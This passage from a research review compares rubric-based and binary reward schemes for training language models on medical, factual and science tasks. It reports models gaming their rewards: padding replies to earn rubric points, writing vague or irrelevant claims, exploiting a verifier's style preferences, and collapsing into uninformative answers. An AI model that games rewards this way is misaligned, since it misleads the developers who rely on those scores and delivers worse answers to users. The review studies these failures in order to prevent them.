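Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the reply complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. If the reply fails any criterion in the group, the product is zero. The group's weight $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights.

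Suppose we group the dose with the question about other medicines, since both concern safe use, and leave the side effects on their own.

| Criteria met | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Dose only | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Side effects and other medicines | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dose and other medicines | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dose and side effects | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A reply can no longer make up for a missing dose by asking about other medicines. But it now gets no credit for stating the dose unless it also asks about other medicines, so the second and fourth replies tie even though only one states the dose.

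The grouping changes how much the model gains by improving on each item. Suppose its replies state the dose 90% of the time and ask about other medicines 20% of the time, independently. In the weighted sum, each percentage point of improvement adds 0.005 to the expected reward for the dose and 0.002 for the other medicines. With the grouping, it adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0014 for the dose and 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0063 for the other medicines. The grouping therefore encourages the model to complete nearly finished groups and gives little reward for isolated items.

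The full method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description with a *failure clause*. The clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of binary verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
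| Same, with half the maximum response length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-must-hold groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric, one yes or no per group | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, four levels per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rating from 1 to 10 for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the responses recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

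The gain came from how the judge and the formula combined the criteria. Scoring each group on four levels did about as well as scoring it yes or no, and a single overall rating did as well as either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore doesn't claim that requiring every criterion in a group to hold is better than giving partial credit within the group. It also didn't test "partially met" verdicts on the separate criteria, so it can't show whether they would make compensation worse.

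#### The remaining shortfall

Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's score. One reason is that ProRubric still adds up the groups, so extra material can earn points. Replies from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The untrained model also had an advantage on this measure because it gave cautious answers that left out much of the required content.

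Without a rubric, the two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric was better than the untrained model. In the medical comparisons where they had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 33% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna chose it 80% of the time. Both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on summed verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded appropriateness. On HealthBench's criteria, it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, but it did worse on complex responses.

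Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal even with their strong judge. On the medical questions, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, while the same judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78%. They attribute the reversal to the content of the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should include and only 9% to accuracy or things it should avoid. The grouping experiment suggests that adding up points also contributes, since the same criteria did less harm when a response had to meet them together. The two explanations are compatible, because a sum does the most harm when a rubric has many items that are easy to satisfy and few penalties.

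In tests on other subjects, summing lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but raised it by 16 in writing.

Developers can also keep a middle level while limiting how much high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others. Yu and colleagues do this with a rule that allows only one "partially met" among the essential criteria.

### All-or-nothing scoring of factual errors

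Graded credit lets true claims compensate for false ones, which is particularly harmful when the reward is meant to prevent false statements. If an answer makes nine true claims and one false one, the share of true claims is 0.90. Adding ten trivial facts raises it to 0.95 without removing the false claim. An all-or-nothing reward gives 0 in both cases, so the model has to remove the false claim to earn any reward.

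Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 models with a binary reward. For each response, a search program retrieved passages from web pages that the researchers had collected in advance. A larger Qwen model then compared the whole response with the passages. The reward was 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

The main comparison was with VeriScore, a continuous reward that splits a response into separate claims and measures the share of them that the documents support. Another comparison used a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

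| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average on ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Overall quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward was 3 points better than the continuous one on long answers and almost 15 points better on short ones. Among tests of general skills, the two rewards differed most on AlpacaEval, where another model judges responses to open-ended requests. The score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the continuous reward but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing one. Models trained on the share of supported claims tended to write vague, safe statements or add true but irrelevant ones.

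With the all-or-nothing reward, the model mostly removed errors and kept correct information. The average biography fell from 30 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The model also learned to answer "I don't know", which it did on 55% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 28% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy on the questions it still attempted rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. When the instructions required an answer to every question, it was about as accurate as before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

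"I don't know" contains no false claim, so it earns the full reward. In the terms used above, $v$ is 1, and the reward alone never favours trying to answer. The model keeps answering because of a separate penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses. Adding information also never raises the reward, since every further claim is another chance to be wrong.

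The comparison with VeriScore changes the checking method as well as the scale. VeriScore looks for support claim by claim, while the binary method looks for contradictions in the whole response. Two further tests help to separate these differences. When the binary method's verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain writing styles, which is fairly direct evidence for a binary scale. But rounding VeriScore to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 still damaged general skills, so a binary reward can fail if it is rounded from a score that the model can already exploit.

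The results are a good argument for scoring factual errors strictly, at least when training also includes something to keep answers informative. They give less support for strict scoring of criteria that require content, where a half-complete reply may be much more useful than an empty one.

### What a single threshold hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues for at least three levels on the grounds that binary verdicts can hide changes in a model's behaviour. As in the earlier threshold models, he treats each verdict as a hidden score $S$ that the judge compares with a threshold $\tau$. Now suppose training changes every score to

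$$S'=\tau+d\,(S-\tau)$$

where $d$ is a positive number. This *stretch* multiplies each score's distance from the threshold by $d$. If $d$ is 0.5, every score moves halfway towards the threshold, and if $d$ is 2, every score moves twice as far away. No score crosses the threshold, so every binary verdict stays the same.

For example, if the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold for "met" is 0.8, about 21% of replies pass. After a stretch with $d=0.5$, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, but the same replies pass. Adding more binary criteria doesn't help, because the scores on each criterion can stretch around that criterion's threshold without changing a verdict.

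A second threshold reveals the change. If "partially met" begins at −0.8, the share of replies graded "not met" falls from 21% to less than 1%. In general, the share of a bell curve below a threshold $\tau$ depends only on $(\tau-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A change that leaves the shares below two thresholds the same must keep both $(\tau_1-\mu)/\sigma$ and $(\tau_2-\mu)/\sigma$ fixed, and therefore also their difference, $(\tau_2-\tau_1)/\sigma$. Since the thresholds don't move, $\sigma$ can't change, and neither can $\mu$. Both shares therefore stay the same only if $d=1$, which leaves the curve unchanged.

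#### What no scale reveals

Any scale with a limited number of levels hides movement within a level. More levels make this problem smaller, but there is another that even continuous scores can't solve. Cole assumes that the score on criterion $j$ is

$$S_j=\lambda_j\theta+\varepsilon_j$$

where $\theta$ is a quality that affects all the criteria, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly it affects criterion $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else. If the average of $\theta$ rises by $\delta$, the average score on each criterion rises by $\delta\lambda_j$. A confident tone that impressed the judge could raise the scores by exactly the same amounts without making the replies any better. The two changes would then produce identical scores, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as known correct answers or a separate judge. In one constructed example, two sets of replies had the same distribution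 of three-level verdicts on all seven criteria, although the model implied an 18-point difference in accuracy.

#### The tests and their limits

Cole trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of mathematics and science problems, with a larger Qwen model judging seven criteria. From those verdicts he estimated the distribution of hidden scores, then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. As the theory guarantees, none of the 14 stretches changed the binary verdicts, but all of them changed the three-level verdicts. With 1,024 responses, a statistical test detected each change at least 96.5% of the time. However, the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a developer wouldn't know.

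The proof that two thresholds are enough requires the scores to follow bell curves before and after the change. It also requires the judge's thresholds to stay fixed, but in both sets of problems they drifted more than random variation would explain. On HealthBench, the model of ordinary improvement predicted the verdicts worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks may be too varied for one shared quality to explain.

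The stretches were also artificial. Four searches through responses from real training runs found no exploit that was completely hidden from the judge's verdicts. The result therefore shows only that binary verdicts can hide this kind of change, not that models learn to take advantage of it.

His results don't favor more than three levels either. Once two thresholds have ruled out a range, a fourth level can't rule out any more, and it adds another threshold to keep fixed. The judge gave the middle grade in about 17% of its verdicts, and in only 7% on one criterion, so finer levels could easily have too few cases to analyse.

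Cole recommends rewarding the three grades as 0, 0.5 and 1, but his theorem is about what a developer can detect, not which behaviours the reward encourages. In the bell-curve example, the stretch leaves a strict binary reward unchanged, so training on that reward doesn't encourage it. The stretch raises the average ternary reward from 0.50 to 0.60, although no more replies are complete. The middle grade therefore makes the stretch visible, but using that grade in the reward also encourages it. A developer can avoid this by asking the judge for three grades, counting "partially met" as 0 in the reward, and tracking how often it occurs.
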